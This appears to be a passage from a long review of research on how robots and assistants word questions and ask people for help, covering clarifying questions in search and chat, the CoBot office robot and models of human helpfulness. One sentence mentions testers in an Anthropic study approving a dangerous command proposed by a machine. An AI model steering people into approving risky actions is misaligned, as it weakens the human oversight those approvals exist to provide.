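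Accuracy matters more in a series of questions because one wrong answer can rule out the right mug. If the owner has a 95% chance of answering each of three questions correctly, the robot has an 86% chance of picking her mug. At 80% per question, this falls to 51%, and pointing at the mugs one by one would probably be better.

The order of questions can also affect how hard they are. Suppose the robot has three questions about mugs and two about the pantry. If it always picks the one with the highest gain, it may switch back and forth between the two subjects. Altmann and Trafton's theory of memory implies that this is harder for the owner, who has to recall each subject after thinking about the other. Keeping the mug questions together should reduce that effort and let her reuse what she has just remembered, but similar questions in a row may encourage her to repeat her last answer. Asking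 two or three at a time on one subject seems a reasonable compromise, and a designer can check it by comparing reply times and later corrections for grouped and mixed questions.

### Context, a guess and some doubt

The robot can also say more than the bare question. Rosenthal, Dey and Veloso studied this in 2009, and Cakmak and Thomaz cite their experiment as work on how extra information makes people's answers to robots more accurate. Rosenthal and Dey (2010), in *Towards maximizing the accuracy of human-labeled sensor data*, found five common ingredients in earlier systems: how much context the question gives, how detailed that context is, a predicted answer, a statement of uncertainty, and a request for further feedback. With most of these included, the mug question becomes:

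"I'm putting away the clean mugs. I think this blue one goes in cupboard A, but I'm not sure. Where does it go, and how can you tell?"

The last clause could teach the robot the colour rule, but the whole thing is 28 words and takes about 11 seconds to say at an ordinary pace. That is as long as the entire interruption in the earlier cost estimate.

A later study by Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey tested such ingredients on 48 Pittsburgh residents. According to *Ask The Right Question* (2012), a blog post about the study, in one part a toy robot watched people build structures from children's blocks and asked them about colours and shapes. In the other, a robot led people through a building and asked for help finding a room. A hidden person controlled both robots. Participants worked under time pressure and could ignore the questions.

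People answered more carefully when the robot expressed uncertainty, and they needed context to answer correctly. The same combination of question elements produced the most accurate answers in both parts of the study. It beat the combination that a group of experts in human-robot interaction had predicted would work best, which is a good reason to test wordings on people before choosing one. Participants responded more readily when the robot was uncertain, but they didn't seem to notice its uncertainty. If they didn't, a designer who asks people whether a phrase helped them may get the wrong answer, and should check the accuracy of their replies instead.

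The value of context depends on where the owner is. An owner who is looking at the mug learns nothing new from "I'm putting away the clean mugs", but one in the next room can't make sense of "A or B?" without that context.

### When a guess steers the answer

Including the robot's guess makes the question easier to answer, but a distracted owner may simply agree with it. To estimate the effect, suppose she answers correctly 80% of the time and otherwise agrees with whatever the robot proposes or picks whichever cupboard it names first. Suppose also that the robot's 70% estimate for cupboard A is accurate.

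| What the robot does | Mugs end up in the right cupboard |
|---|---|
| Puts them in A without asking | 70% |
| Asks "Shall I put them in A?" | 94% |
| Asks "A or B?", naming either one first at random | 90% |
| Asks "Shall I put them in B?" | 86% |

Proposing a guess helps because an owner who agrees without thinking is then probably agreeing with something true. Under these assumptions, it works better than asking a neutral question whenever the guess is right more than half the time, however inattentive the owner is.

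The disadvantage is that the remaining 6% of errors are all cases in which she wanted B and the robot had guessed A, the cases the question was meant to catch. A robot that treats every "yes" as certain will become more and more confident in its own mistakes. In this example, a "yes" should raise its estimate for A from 70% to 92%. Careless answers to the neutral question don't favour either cupboard, so they do less damage to what the robot learns over time.

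A robot's suggestions may not influence people as strongly as a person's. *Robot inquisition keeps witnesses on the right track* (2013) describes an experiment by Cindy Bethel's team at Mississippi State University. A hundred people watched a slide show of a theft and then answered questions from either a person or a small humanoid robot. Some questions mentioned objects that had not been in the scene. When a person asked them, the witnesses' recall was 40% less accurate than that of witnesses who had heard no false details. According to the university's copy of the article, the robot's misleading questions had no effect.

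The four groups probably had about 25 people each, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. It also tested whether false details get into people's memories, not whether people accept a proposal to end a conversation. But *In the same boat* found that people were more likely to follow a robot's suggestions when it referred to their earlier conversation or to the surroundings they shared. The testers who approved a dangerous command in Anthropic's study also accepted a machine's proposal with little resistance.

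The right wording therefore depends on the damage a careless "yes" would do. For the mugs, the robot can state its guess. If it needs approval to throw out a chipped bowl, it should ask "Shall I keep this?", so that an owner who agrees without listening doesn't lose the bowl. When the robot is trying to learn a lasting preference, a neutral question is worth the small loss in accuracy that evening.

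### Asking for physical help

Suppose a robot can't open a stuck cupboard door and needs its owner's help. If it says only "I need help", she has to find the robot and work out what is wrong. A better request names the object and the action and makes clear when she can stop, as in "Could you pull the left-hand door open?"

To word a question, the robot can reverse the method that Terashima and colleagues use to identify an object, and look for the shortest description that fits only one thing the person can see. "The door" is enough if there is only one. If there are two, the robot can say "the left-hand door", but a person facing the robot might take that to mean her own left. Pointing avoids that problem. Cakmak and Thomaz's human learners pointed at, touched or held up an object in about a quarter of their feature queries, and a robot can do the same when it asks for help.

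The robot should also say why it is asking if the reason isn't visible. *Phrasing Questions* (2009), which proposes a method for wording robots' questions, argues that the phrasing should show why the robot is asking and guide the listener towards the kind of answer it needs. An owner who hears "The hinge is stuck" learns that she may have to pull hard and that the robot needs her help.

The findings of *In the same boat* suggest that a robot may get more help if it refers to something it shares with the person, as in "the door you fixed on Monday has stuck again." Such a reference would be a disadvantage in a question about the person's preferences, because it might also make them more likely to accept the robot's suggestion. "Could you, when you next get up?" is courteous because it lets the person refuse or wait, and it takes only a second or two, whereas a long apology takes up more of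 their time.

### Common faults and a checklist

**Bundled questions** ask two things at once. If the owner says "no" to "Shall I put the mugs in A and the plates on the left?", she may be objecting to the mugs, the plates or both, so the robot has to ask again or guess. The long mug question above has the same problem, since "A" answers only half of it.

Robots use jargon when they describe the world the way they store it. Simon's question about the bottle concerned "maintaining the end-effector orientation about the x-axis at about 90 degrees", but the robot avoided those terms by tilting the bottle while it asked. A coding agent can likewise say "this deletes the folder of old reports" instead of showing only the command.

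A robot wastes a question when it asks about something it could look up. Cakmak and Thomaz let their human learners replay the videos so that nobody would need to ask about something already in them. A robot should check its recordings and look in the cupboards before it asks where the mugs are.

Before the robot speaks, a designer can have it check the following:

1. It can't find the answer by looking, or by reading what the owner has already told it.
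2. The question asks for one thing.
3. The form suits the purpose. A label or comparison is enough for tonight's mugs, and a feature query is better for a rule that covers all of them. An open question is worth the extra effort when the robot suspects an exception.
4. The owner can tell the options apart and is likely to care which one it picks.
5. She can see the object, or the question names it in words she would use.
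6. If the question includes a guess, a careless "yes" would do no lasting harm.
7. She knows what kinds of answer the robot understands, including "it depends" if it can deal with that.

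## Clarifying questions in search and chat

Someone who has just typed a request into a search engine or a chat assistant is waiting for a response, so a clarifying question at that moment doesn't interrupt another task. It does delay the answer, and she has to read the question and reply. She may also conclude that the assistant hasn't understood her. If the assistant works for ten minutes before asking, she has probably turned to something else by then, and the question is an ordinary interruption.

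Research on clarifying questions grew out of web search. *Asking Clarifying Questions in Open-Domain Information-Seeking Conversations* (Aliannejadi, Crestani and colleagues, 2019) notes that people often can't put a complex need into one query, so they have to scan several pages of results or reword the query. A system could instead ask them what they mean. The paper's dataset, Qulac, lets researchers compare question-asking systems without live users, so it can't show whether people want the questions. Later studies with real users mostly found that useful questions help and that poor ones can be worse than none.

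### Which questions people click

Zamani, Mitra and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification*, studied Bing's clarification pane, which sits between the search bar and the results and shows one question with two to five clickable answers. They measured how often people clicked across 74.6 million displays, covering 5.5 million different queries. The paper reports each click rate relative to the average pane's, which is set to 1.

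| Type of query or pane | Relative click rate |
|---|---|
| Query written as a question | 1.58 |
| Other queries | 0.96 |
| Query with one meaning and several aspects | 1.52 |
| Query with several meanings | 0.70 |
| Pane with two answers | 0.95 |
| Pane with three answers | 1.05 |
| Pane with four or five answers | 1.03 |

The wording of the question mattered more than the number of answers. Bing most often asked general questions such as "What would you like to know about ...?", which fit almost any query but got relatively few clicks. Specific questions such as "Who are you shopping for?" got many more, and the difference between wordings was as large as 500%.

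Clarification panes got less than half as many clicks for queries with several meanings as for queries with several aspects, even though queries with several meanings seem to need clarifying most. Zamani and colleagues suggest that one meaning often dominates, so the top result already suits most people and they skip the question. But a question can still be useful when one answer dominates. When Bing asked which version of Windows people wanted, Windows 10 got over ten times as many clicks as the other versions. Some of those people may have noticed that their query was ambiguous only when they saw the question.

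Clicks show interest, but the evidence that the panes helped is weaker. The researchers counted a search as dissatisfying if the person left a result almost immediately or soon reworded the query. The dissatisfaction rate was 16.6% lower in sessions where people used a pane than across Bing overall. As Zamani and colleagues point out, Bing doesn't show panes for many queries, so the two groups of searches differ. People may also have clicked mainly when the question suited them.

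Search users who dislike a clarification pane can ignore it and read the results below. A spoken assistant can't offer that choice, and *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022), a survey of the field, concludes that such an assistant has to decide at every step whether to ask or to answer. In *Toward Voice Query Clarification* (2018), Kiesel and colleagues had users rate their satisfaction with several kinds of spoken clarification of ambiguous queries. According to Zamani and colleagues, Kiesel's team concluded that people like a voice assistant to prompt them for clarification. Long lists are a particular problem in speech because the listener has to remember them. Bahrami's slides on the same line of work, *Query Clarification in Voice Search* (2018), illustrate this with the question "What was the first option?"

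### Good, mediocre and poor questions

Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2023), in *Users Meet Clarifying Questions*, compared questions of different quality in a large laboratory study of web search. Good questions improved people's satisfaction and helped them find relevant pages, while mediocre and poor ones did harm. They conclude that a system with only mediocre or poor questions to offer may do better to let people search without them.

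Zou, Sun and colleagues, in *Asking Clarifying Questions: to Benefit or to Disturb Users in Web Search?*, looked at several questions in a row. In their study, 89 people did search tasks with a pane like Bing's, and one task was to plan a holiday in Bellevue, Washington. The questions for it show how the three grades differ:

- **Good:** "Which Bellevue are you interested in?", with five places to choose from.
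- **Mediocre:** "Do you need information about Bellevue in Nebraska?", with "Yes" or "No, Bellevue in Washington" as the answers.
- **Poor:** "What would you like to know about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York?", with answers such as "History" and "Address".

The mediocre question still leads the holidaymaker to the right place, but the poor one leaves her with no correct answer because it assumes she wants a hospital on the other side of the country.

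A poor question led to worse search results and lower satisfaction. People also explored the results less after a good question if a poor one had come before it, and more after a poor question if a good one had come first. A good follow-up partly made up for a poor question, which supports trying again after a bad one. Showing only good questions worked even better, and people found more, felt more satisfied and finished sooner than when the system always showed a question.

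In the laboratory study, experts wrote the questions by hand, and the researchers kept only those that experts and pilot users had graded alike. A live system can't sort its questions so cleanly. Trained annotators judged Bing's panes for 2,000 queries and rated 6.4% good, 86.5% fair and 7.1% bad. "Fair" meant acceptable but with at least one fault, often a missing meaning, which is close to the laboratory definition of "mediocre". If the two grades match, most of Bing's panes were of the harmful kind. The lower dissatisfaction at Bing was measured only among people who chose to click, so it leaves out those who saw a mediocre pane and ignored it.

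### How many questions people answer

People will answer many questions when they are looking for something specific. *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020) tested an experimental online product search system that asked users questions to find a target product. Users answered between 11 and 21 questions on average. Most continued until they reached the product, but some stopped because they were tired or the questions seemed irrelevant. Between 66% and 84% of users found the system helpful.

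However, 12–17% of their answers contradicted the description of the product they were looking for. If each answer has an 85% chance of being right and mistakes are independent, the chance that 11 answers are all right is only 17%. A system that discards every product that conflicts with an answer would then discard the right one five times in six, so it should rank such products lower instead.

These figures don't show how many questions users will tolerate from chat assistants, because they may have no single target in mind and can't always see that each answer brings them closer to what they want. Experiments with simulated users, such as Dong and colleagues' comparison of fixed numbers of questions, can't show this either, because simulated users get tired only if they are programmed to.

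### What two questions did to people's checking

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, tested clarifying questions in chat on 180 people recruited online. Each person worked through three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock, planning a trip to New York or finding a flat. The assistant asked half of them two questions about their preferences, each with two possible answers, before replying, and replied to the rest straight away. Everyone could see a list of firm requirements, such as having the lock installed within a week. One of the three replies met all the requirements and the other two each broke one. People could accept a reply as it was or ask for changes.

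| Measure | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the assistant (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| "Understood which requirements and preferences mattered to me" (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Seconds spent reading the reply | 80.7 | 55.0 |
| Asked for a change to suit their taste | 19% | 11% |
| Accepted a correct reply unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty reply unchanged | 39% | 52% |

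The questions made people feel better understood, and few people found them a burden. But people then read the replies faster and accepted more of the faulty ones. They were most likely to miss a fault in something the assistant had asked about, accepting 60% of those replies compared with 43% when the fault lay elsewhere. For example, someone who had said she would install the lock herself might get one that she could install but that would take two weeks to arrive. Seeing her own choice in the reply may have made her feel that the matter was settled.

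Acceptance rose by about the same amount for correct replies (15 percentage points) as for faulty ones (13 points), so people didn't become much worse at telling them apart. Whether the increase is good depends on how often the assistant is wrong. In the experiment, two replies in three were faulty. If only one in ten were, the questions would lead people to accept, without further discussion, about 13 more correct replies and about one more faulty one out of every 100. That is a good trade for choosing earphones but probably a bad one for signing a lease.

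The comparison also overstates the value of the questions, because without them the assistant chose between the two possible preferences at random, and its replies suited people only by luck. A real assistant could guess better or say what it had assumed. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a reply that fits. Nobody had to use the lock. When the assistant asked questions, it always asked two, so the study doesn't show how many questions it would take for satisfaction to start falling.

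Zheng and colleagues recommend that an assistant check its work most carefully on the points it asked about, because people are least likely to check those themselves. They also suggest that the assistant show which requirements it has checked and which parts of its reply rest on assumptions. Marking a whole subject as "covered" could make people even less likely to check it.

### Why training discourages questions

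Chat assistants often answer ambiguous requests without asking. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) attribute this to developers training assistants on ratings of single replies, a more specific version of the explanation in *AssistanceZero*. A rater who compares an answer with a clarifying question can't see what the question would have led to, so she tends to prefer the answer, even if it rests on a guess.

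Suppose 100 people ask when *Welcome to the Jungle* came out, and 60 mean the film while 40 mean the song. Each person scores the result out of 10, giving 9 for the date they wanted, 2 for the other date and 5 for a clarifying question. They take off a point for each extra message they have to write.

| Assistant's reply | Average score at once | Average score after the next turn |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the film's date | 6.2 | 6.2 |
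| Asks "The film or the song?" | 5.0 | 8.0 |

A model trained on the first column learns to give the film's date, and a model trained on the second learns to ask a question. The second column assumes that everyone answers the question correctly. If 15% don't, as in the product search, the score for asking falls to about 7.0, still above 6.2.

Zhang, Knox and Choi propose collecting ratings in the second way. Raters answer each candidate clarifying question, see the reply that follows, and then judge whether they got what they wanted. If a clarifying question and a direct answer do equally well, the direct answer wins, which discourages needless questions. They tested this with simulated users on 1,960 factual questions, of which 1,172 were ambiguous and had an average of 3.7 correct answers each. The table shows F1, a score from 0 to 100 for how well the model's answers matched the ones users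 expected.

| How the model was trained | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| To answer at once | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always to ask, using ratings of single replies | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always to ask, using the outcome after the next turn | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| To choose between asking and answering, using that outcome | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Looking one turn ahead raised the scores by four to six points over single-reply ratings. Both methods ranked questions only against other questions, so the result shows that single-reply ratings are poor at picking out useful questions, but not that raters prefer answers over questions. Zhang, Knox and Choi present that preference as speculation.

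*CLAIM* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that raters always prefer an immediate answer over a clarifying question. Experts and ordinary users compared single replies from a model trained to ask for clarification with replies from other models. The trained model won more often than it lost against most of them, although its lead shrank against the strongest. The replies came from benchmarks built to test clarification, so the raters may have been more willing than usual to reward a question. Ratings of single replies don't show whether a question changes the outcome, and neither do ratings of the questions alone. In one comparison in *Curiosity by Design* (2025), a paper on a coding assistant, computing students scored two models' clarifying questions side by side, so a sensible-sounding question can score well without making any difference to the code.

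The simulated users also had an advantage over real ones, because the simulation was given the correct answer to the original request before it replied to a clarifying question. A real person who asks for a date doesn't know it and can't hint at it. The researchers dropped any reply that contained the correct answer, but hints could still get through. This may be why asking helped even on unambiguous questions, where Llama 2 scored 38.3 after asking and 25.4 when it answered at once.

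Training improved the models' questions more than their decisions about when to ask. The Llama 2 model that could choose whether to ask did so in 56% of cases. Its choices matched human judgments of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for asking at random at the same rate.

### Asking, assuming or answering both

The scoring above treats a direct answer as the end of the conversation. But a person who wanted the song can write "no, the song" and get the date one message later. The assistant can make this easier by stating its assumption, as in "The film came out in [year]. If you meant the song, tell me." It can also give both dates at once. The best reply depends mainly on how much unwanted text the person has to read.

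The same 60 people who mean the film and 40 who mean the song might ask for anything from a date to a long report. A person who reads about the wrong one loses 0.2 points if the answer is a single line, 1 point if it is a page and 4 points if it is a long report. A person still loses 1 point for an extra message.

| Assistant's reply | One line | One page | Long report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks first | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
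| Answers for the film and says so | 8.5 | 8.2 | 7.0 |
| Answers for both | 8.8 | 8.0 | 5.0 |

The assistant should give both dates, write one page on the film with its assumption stated, and ask before it writes a long report. The costs are invented, but the order probably holds for many requests. The best choice also depends on how evenly the meanings are split. If 90 of the 100 people meant the film, stating the assumption would score 8.5 even for the long report and beat asking. Bing's users seem to have followed this pattern when they skipped questions about queries with one dominant meaning.

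Answering on an assumption works only if the user can see the assumption. A bare date looks equally plausible for a film and a song. If half of the people who wanted the song failed to notice the mistake, the score for a one-line answer would fall from 8.5 to 7.4, below the score for asking. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people who got no questions accepted 39% of faulty replies even with the list of requirements beside them. An assistant should state its assumption at the top of the answer and name the alternative.

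Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built an assistant to compare asking with acting and tested it with simulated users. It asked fewer questions when users could correct a wrong answer than when they couldn't, and the total of questions and corrections also fell. All the other methods asked more questions when users could correct them than when they couldn't. Human judges agreed with the simulation in 72 of 89 cases on whether a user would accept an answer.

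Giving several answers at once works best when a question has only a few readings. Zhang, Knox and Choi suggest it for that case but did not test it. Their ambiguous questions had almost four answers on average. A list of four dates is easy to skim but tiring to hear from a voice assistant, so a spoken reply should answer one reading and state the assumption, or ask which reading the user meant.

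An assistant can also answer and ask in the same reply, which is the closest a chat can get to Bing's pane. It answers the most likely reading of the request and ends with one question that the person is free to ignore. She gets an answer without having to reply first, and loses only the time it takes to read the question if it's mediocre. This doesn't work before an action that can't be undone, such as booking a flight.

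## Robots that ask passers-by and office workers for help

A robot that carries things around a building often needs help from people who never asked it for anything. For example, it may reach a lift button it can't press when the person who sent it is three floors away. A chat assistant, by contrast, questions the person who made the request, who has a reason to answer. The robot's designer has to decide whom it may ask, how far it should travel to find them, and how to spread its requests among people who are free to refuse.

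### What CoBot could not do

*An Effective Personal Mobile Robot Agent Through Symbiotic Human-Robot Interaction* (Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso, 2010) describes the idea behind symbiotic autonomy, in which a robot runs errands for people and they help it in return. Neither side directs the other, whereas a supervised robot has an operator who can take over.

CoBot, a wheeled robot, led visitors to their meetings in an office building at Carnegie Mellon University. It had no arms, so it couldn't open doors, pick up coffee or press lift buttons, and it sometimes lost track of where it was.

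CoBot gave each action a probability of success and asked for help when that probability fell below a threshold. The probability was always zero for opening a door, but it varied for moving around because CoBot worked out its position from the strength of wifi signals. CoBot kept many guesses about where it was and checked them for two warning signs. These were a standard deviation of more than 2 metres and a conflict in which some guesses implied that it should turn and others that it should go straight on.

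Rosenthal and colleagues sent CoBot to 12 meetings along an 818-metre route, using a different rule for asking for help each time. The visitor answered by clicking on CoBot's position on a map, which took about 8 seconds.

| When CoBot asked where it was | Questions | Seconds waiting for answers | Seconds driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 1,666 |
| Wide spread and conflict together | 8 | 64 | 1,547 |
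| Wide spread | 25 | 200 | 1,523 |
| Conflict | 38 | 304 | 1,495 |
| Either one | 62 | 496 | 1,511 |

Every rule for when the robot should ask for help reduced driving time, but only the strictest reduced the total trip time. Under that rule the robot asked 8 questions and the trip took 1,653 seconds, compared with 1,692 with no questions and 2,015 with 62. It also never asked in corridors, where the robot should go straight on even if it is unsure of its position by several metres, so an answer would not change what it does. The saving of 39 seconds is small, but the visitor walking with the robot saved that time too.

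Five real visitors then followed CoBot to four meetings each. Four thought it asked too often, and four said they would use it again. The one who would not use it again had rated the number of questions most harshly, and said he would reconsider if it asked fewer.

### Two weeks of asking for the lift

In *Symbiotic-Autonomous Service Robots for User-Requested Tasks in a Multi-Floor Building*, Veloso, Biswas and colleagues (2012) let everyone in the building book a later CoBot for errands on four floors. The robot was available for two hours every weekday over two weeks, and people used it to carry printouts and snacks, deliver spoken messages and escort visitors.

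To ride a lift, CoBot asked someone to press the up or down button, show it on a touch screen which of the two lifts was going its way, and hold the door. Inside, it asked the helper to select its floor and tell it when it arrived. If the helper was wrong about the floor, CoBot detected the mistake as soon as it got out, because the researchers had put a different marker on the ceiling outside the lifts on each floor. It then asked for help taking the lift again. The team also taught CoBot to read the floor number from the display inside the lift, so it had to ask whether it had arrived only if its camera failed.

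CoBot completed 140 tasks in 9 hours and 13 minutes. It spent 1 hour and 2 minutes of that time waiting for help with lifts, and 1 hour and 18 minutes waiting for the people at either end of a task to load it, unload it or tell it that it could leave. Only 66 tasks involved a lift, so the wait for lift help averaged just under a minute per lift task, compared with about half a minute per task for the people who were expecting the robot.

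Veloso and colleagues conclude that occupants were willing to help, including some who had never booked a task. Someone usually helped quickly, but the waiting times don't measure how many people walked past first. Novelty probably shortened the waits, since people followed the robot around in the first days to see how it worked. CoBot could also fall back on the research group, which it emailed if nobody had helped after five minutes.

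### How far people will go

People waiting for a lift can help CoBot with almost no extra effort, because they were going to press the button anyway. When nobody is there, CoBot can wait or fetch someone from an office. In *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, Rosenthal and Veloso (2012) surveyed 50 people about this choice. They showed respondents maps of the building with the robot and possible helpers in different places, and asked whom the robot should approach. They then asked respondents when they would help if they worked in one of the offices.

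- **Where to look first:** Respondents thought the robot should check the lift before trying a nearby office in 60% of cases, and the kitchen in 80% of cases when it needed coffee.
- **Distance:** Most were willing to walk up to 15 metres, and 17.4% would come from anywhere in the building. Three-quarters said the robot should ask whoever was closer. Others would let it ask someone further away if it passed that person's office first.
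- **History:** Being in a meeting, having helped recently and having had many requests that week all made people reliably less willing.
- **Wasted trips:** If nobody else was at the lift when they got there, 69% would help again within eight hours. If someone else had turned up in the meantime, only 47% would.

Participants were responding to imagined situations in a 45-minute questionnaire, and they may be less willing to help when a robot appears at the office door. The finding about wasted trips is still useful to designers because it shows that a needless request also makes the next one less likely to succeed.

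### A passer-by, an office worker or a supervisor

Rosenthal and Veloso turned these preferences into a planner. CoBot always goes to the lift first and waits there for a limited time. It then works out the expected cost of trying each office and goes to the cheapest. Simplified slightly, the cost of office *o* is:

cost(o) = T + α × [A + w × (H + u × U + (1 − e) × F) + (1 − w) × F] + (1 − α) × F

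- T is the cost of the robot's trip to the office.
- α is the chance that someone is in, and A is the cost of disturbing that person.
- w is the chance that the person agrees, which depends on how busy they are and how recently and how often they have helped. H is the cost of bringing them to the lift.
- u is the chance that someone else is at the lift by then, and U is the cost of the wasted trip.
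- e is the chance that the helper knows what to do.
- F is the cost of failing.

In the full version, the robot replans after every failure, which takes too long to compute in a building with many offices. So Rosenthal and Veloso's program uses a fixed cost for failure.

Suppose CoBot needs the lift on a quiet afternoon. The occupant of the nearer office, 5 metres away, is busy and already helped this morning. The occupant of the further office, 15 metres away, is free and hasn't seen the robot all week. All costs below are invented and combine the robot's time and the person's, in seconds. A wasted trip has a 20% chance and costs 60 seconds. Anyone can press a lift button, so e is 1. If the request fails, CoBot calls a supervisor, which costs 600 seconds because the robot waits for five minutes and the supervisor works for five minutes.

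| | Nearer office | Further office |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's trip (T) | 10 | 30 |
| Chance that someone is in (α) | 60% | 90% |
| Cost of disturbing them (A) | 90 | 20 |
| Chance that they agree (w) | 40% | 80% |
| Cost of the walk to the lift and back (H) | 25 | 75 |
| Overall chance of getting help (α × w) | 24% | 72% |
| **Expected cost** | **529** | **279** |

Going to the further office carries a much lower penalty, almost entirely because the robot is more likely to get help there. The 76% chance of leaving the nearer office without help matters far more than the walk. Calling the supervisor at once would carry a penalty of 600, more than trying either office.

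Whether CoBot should wait at the lift depends on how often people use it. If 70% of them help and one comes by every minute, the expected wait is about 86 seconds, so CoBot should stay. If one comes by every ten minutes, as might happen during lectures, the expected wait is 857 seconds, and it should go to the further office. The two options are equal when someone comes by about every three and a quarter minutes. A robot that records lift traffic by hour could make this choice without first waiting several minutes at an empty lift.

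Rosenthal and Veloso tested their planner in simulation and on a real robot. They report that it finished tasks sooner than a robot that waited indefinitely at the lift, while limiting how many people it interrupted in their offices.

### Learning who helps, and when

The planner needs an estimate of how willing each person is to help, but one refusal is hard to interpret because the person may dislike helping robots or may be late for a meeting. Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning*, built a model that separates these personal and situational factors.

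In an online game, 140 players each acted as an IT administrator who walked around a virtual office with 31 rooms to look after its computers, usually against a time limit. A mail robot that was new to the building sometimes stopped the player and asked to be led to a room. The researchers varied how much time players had and how often the robot asked. Players led the robot to the right room after 29% of requests, clicked "Can't Help" after 21% and ignored 45%. In the remaining cases, they led it wrongly or accepted by mistake.

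The model calculates the probability that a person helps:

P(help) = 1 / (1 + e^−f), where f = h − 0.05 − 5.90 × b − 8.60 × b × r

Here h is the person's helpfulness, which is 0 for the average person. The robot can't observe it directly. Busyness, b, is the least time the person needs to reach the next task divided by the time available, so it is 0 during a break. The last term uses r, the share of the robot's last five encounters with this person in which it asked for help. Because r is multiplied by b, frequent requests put people off only when they are busy. The table applies the formula to people of average helpfulness and to people one standard deviation below and above average.

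| Situation | Less helpful | Average | More helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a break | 8% | 49% | 92% |
| Just enough time to help, asked one time in five | 3% | 24% | 78% |
| Just enough time to help, asked every time | 1% | 11% | 58% |
| No time to spare, asked one time in five | 1% | 7% | 46% |
| No time to spare, asked every time | under 1% | 1% | 8% |

A more helpful person with no time to spare is about as likely to help as an average person on a break, provided the robot hasn't asked too often. The full model correctly predicted 78% of responses from players who were not in its training data. Accuracy was 70% without personal helpfulness, 71% without busyness and frequency, and 69% without any of the three. The last version was right that often mostly because the response was usually "no".

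The robot starts with the same belief about everyone, a bell curve centred on 0, and updates it after every request using Bayes' rule:

new belief in h ∝ (probability of this response if the person's helpfulness is h + noise) × old belief in h

Suppose the robot thinks a stranger is equally likely to be the less helpful or the more helpful person in the table. If she refuses during a break, the chance that she is the more helpful one falls from 50% to 8%, because the more helpful person would nearly always say yes then. If she refuses when she has no time to spare, the chance falls only to 35%, because the more helpful person would often refuse then too.

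The noise term accounts for factors the model leaves out, such as a passing mood or a room that is out of the person's way. It pulls very high and very low probabilities towards the middle, so each answer changes the robot's estimate of a person less. If it moved each probability 0.1 towards the middle, the refusal during the break would leave an 18% chance that she is the more helpful person, instead of 8%.

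The robot uses these beliefs to decide whether to ask each person it meets for help. It earns 1 point for reaching the right room and loses 0.2 for every request. If it doesn't ask, or the person refuses, it picks one of the 31 rooms at random. If only the current encounter mattered, asking would be worthwhile when the chance of help is above about 21%. But the planner also considers later encounters, so the robot may ask a stranger partly to learn how helpful she is, or hold back because another request now would make a later one less likely to succeed.

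Nanavati and colleagues tested the planner on 100 new players. Each played one game with the full model and one with a simpler model, and met the robot 20 times in each game.

| Average per game | Full model | Ignores personal helpfulness | Ignores busyness and frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 7.8 | 9.6 | 10.4 |
| Requests that got help | 3.8 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Requests without help | 3.9 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
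| Right rooms reached | 4.3 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Points | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

About half of the full model's requests got help, compared with a third of the other models'. Nanavati and colleagues report that it did 1.5 times as well, but that ratio depends on the 0.2 points they subtracted for each request. With the full model, the robot reached only 10–13% more rooms, a difference that could be due to chance, so the clearest gain is that it made fewer requests to people who would refuse.

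The problem was easier in the game than it would be in a real office because the robot had exact information about how busy the player was, it never met anyone else, and ignoring it had no social consequences. A physical robot would have to estimate busyness from signs such as walking speed or a calendar, and the figures in the formula would probably change.

### Asking strangers in the street

A delivery robot outdoors meets most people only once, so it can't learn from past encounters with them. *Robots That Successfully Elicit Help from Humans*, by Alarifi, Silaghi and Rahil, describes an experiment by Weiss and colleagues in which a robot with no map or GPS asked pedestrians in Munich the way to Marienplatz, the city's central square. It arrived after two hours. This shows that the method can work, but not how many people ignored the robot. The paper also mentions hitchBOT, a robot that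 was travelling across the United States with strangers' help until someone destroyed it in Philadelphia in 2015.

In an experiment at the Florida Institute of Technology, a small humanoid robot stood by a door and asked 45 passers-by to open it, and 19 did (42%). The wording of the request made no reliable difference. Of the people who didn't help, 73% said afterwards that they would have liked to know more about the robot's abilities or what it would do next, compared with 32% of those who helped. Some of those who refused may have come up with this reason afterwards, but a robot can easily explain its request by adding something like "so I can get to the library".

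Yu, Hoggenmüller and Tomitsch (2024), in *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots*, tried to make helping more enjoyable. In virtual reality, 24 people met a delivery robot that needed them to step aside, press a traffic-light button or push it free. The robot asked by speaking, showing a sad face, or projecting a simple game onto the ground. When it needed a push, for example, the game showed Pac-Man in front of it, with ghosts to chase in the direction it needed to go.

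People said they were more willing to help when the robot used a projected game to ask than when it spoke. The difference was reliable only when they had to push the robot, the most tiring of the three tasks, and one participant said the game was a distraction from the effort. Speech was the clearest of the three ways of asking, but people found it the rudest. Some mistook the projected games for advertisements.

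People helped about equally often whichever request the robot made, in 209 of the 216 encounters overall. That is far more than the 42% at the real door, probably because they had come to take part in a study about robots and weren't on their way somewhere else. Yu and colleagues' results show which request people liked, but not whether a game would stop someone who is late for work. A few participants also said they would stop responding to spoken requests if they heard them every day, and the study was too short to show whether people would keep responding to a game for longer.

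### After the robot has done damage

A robot that asks for help has often just failed at something in front of the people it is asking. In *Interaction Needs and Opportunities for Failing Robots*, Morales, Carter and colleagues had 64 people stand across a table from a large two-armed robot while it packed their groceries. The robot failed to pick up a small cereal box, and the researchers recorded whether the person helped.

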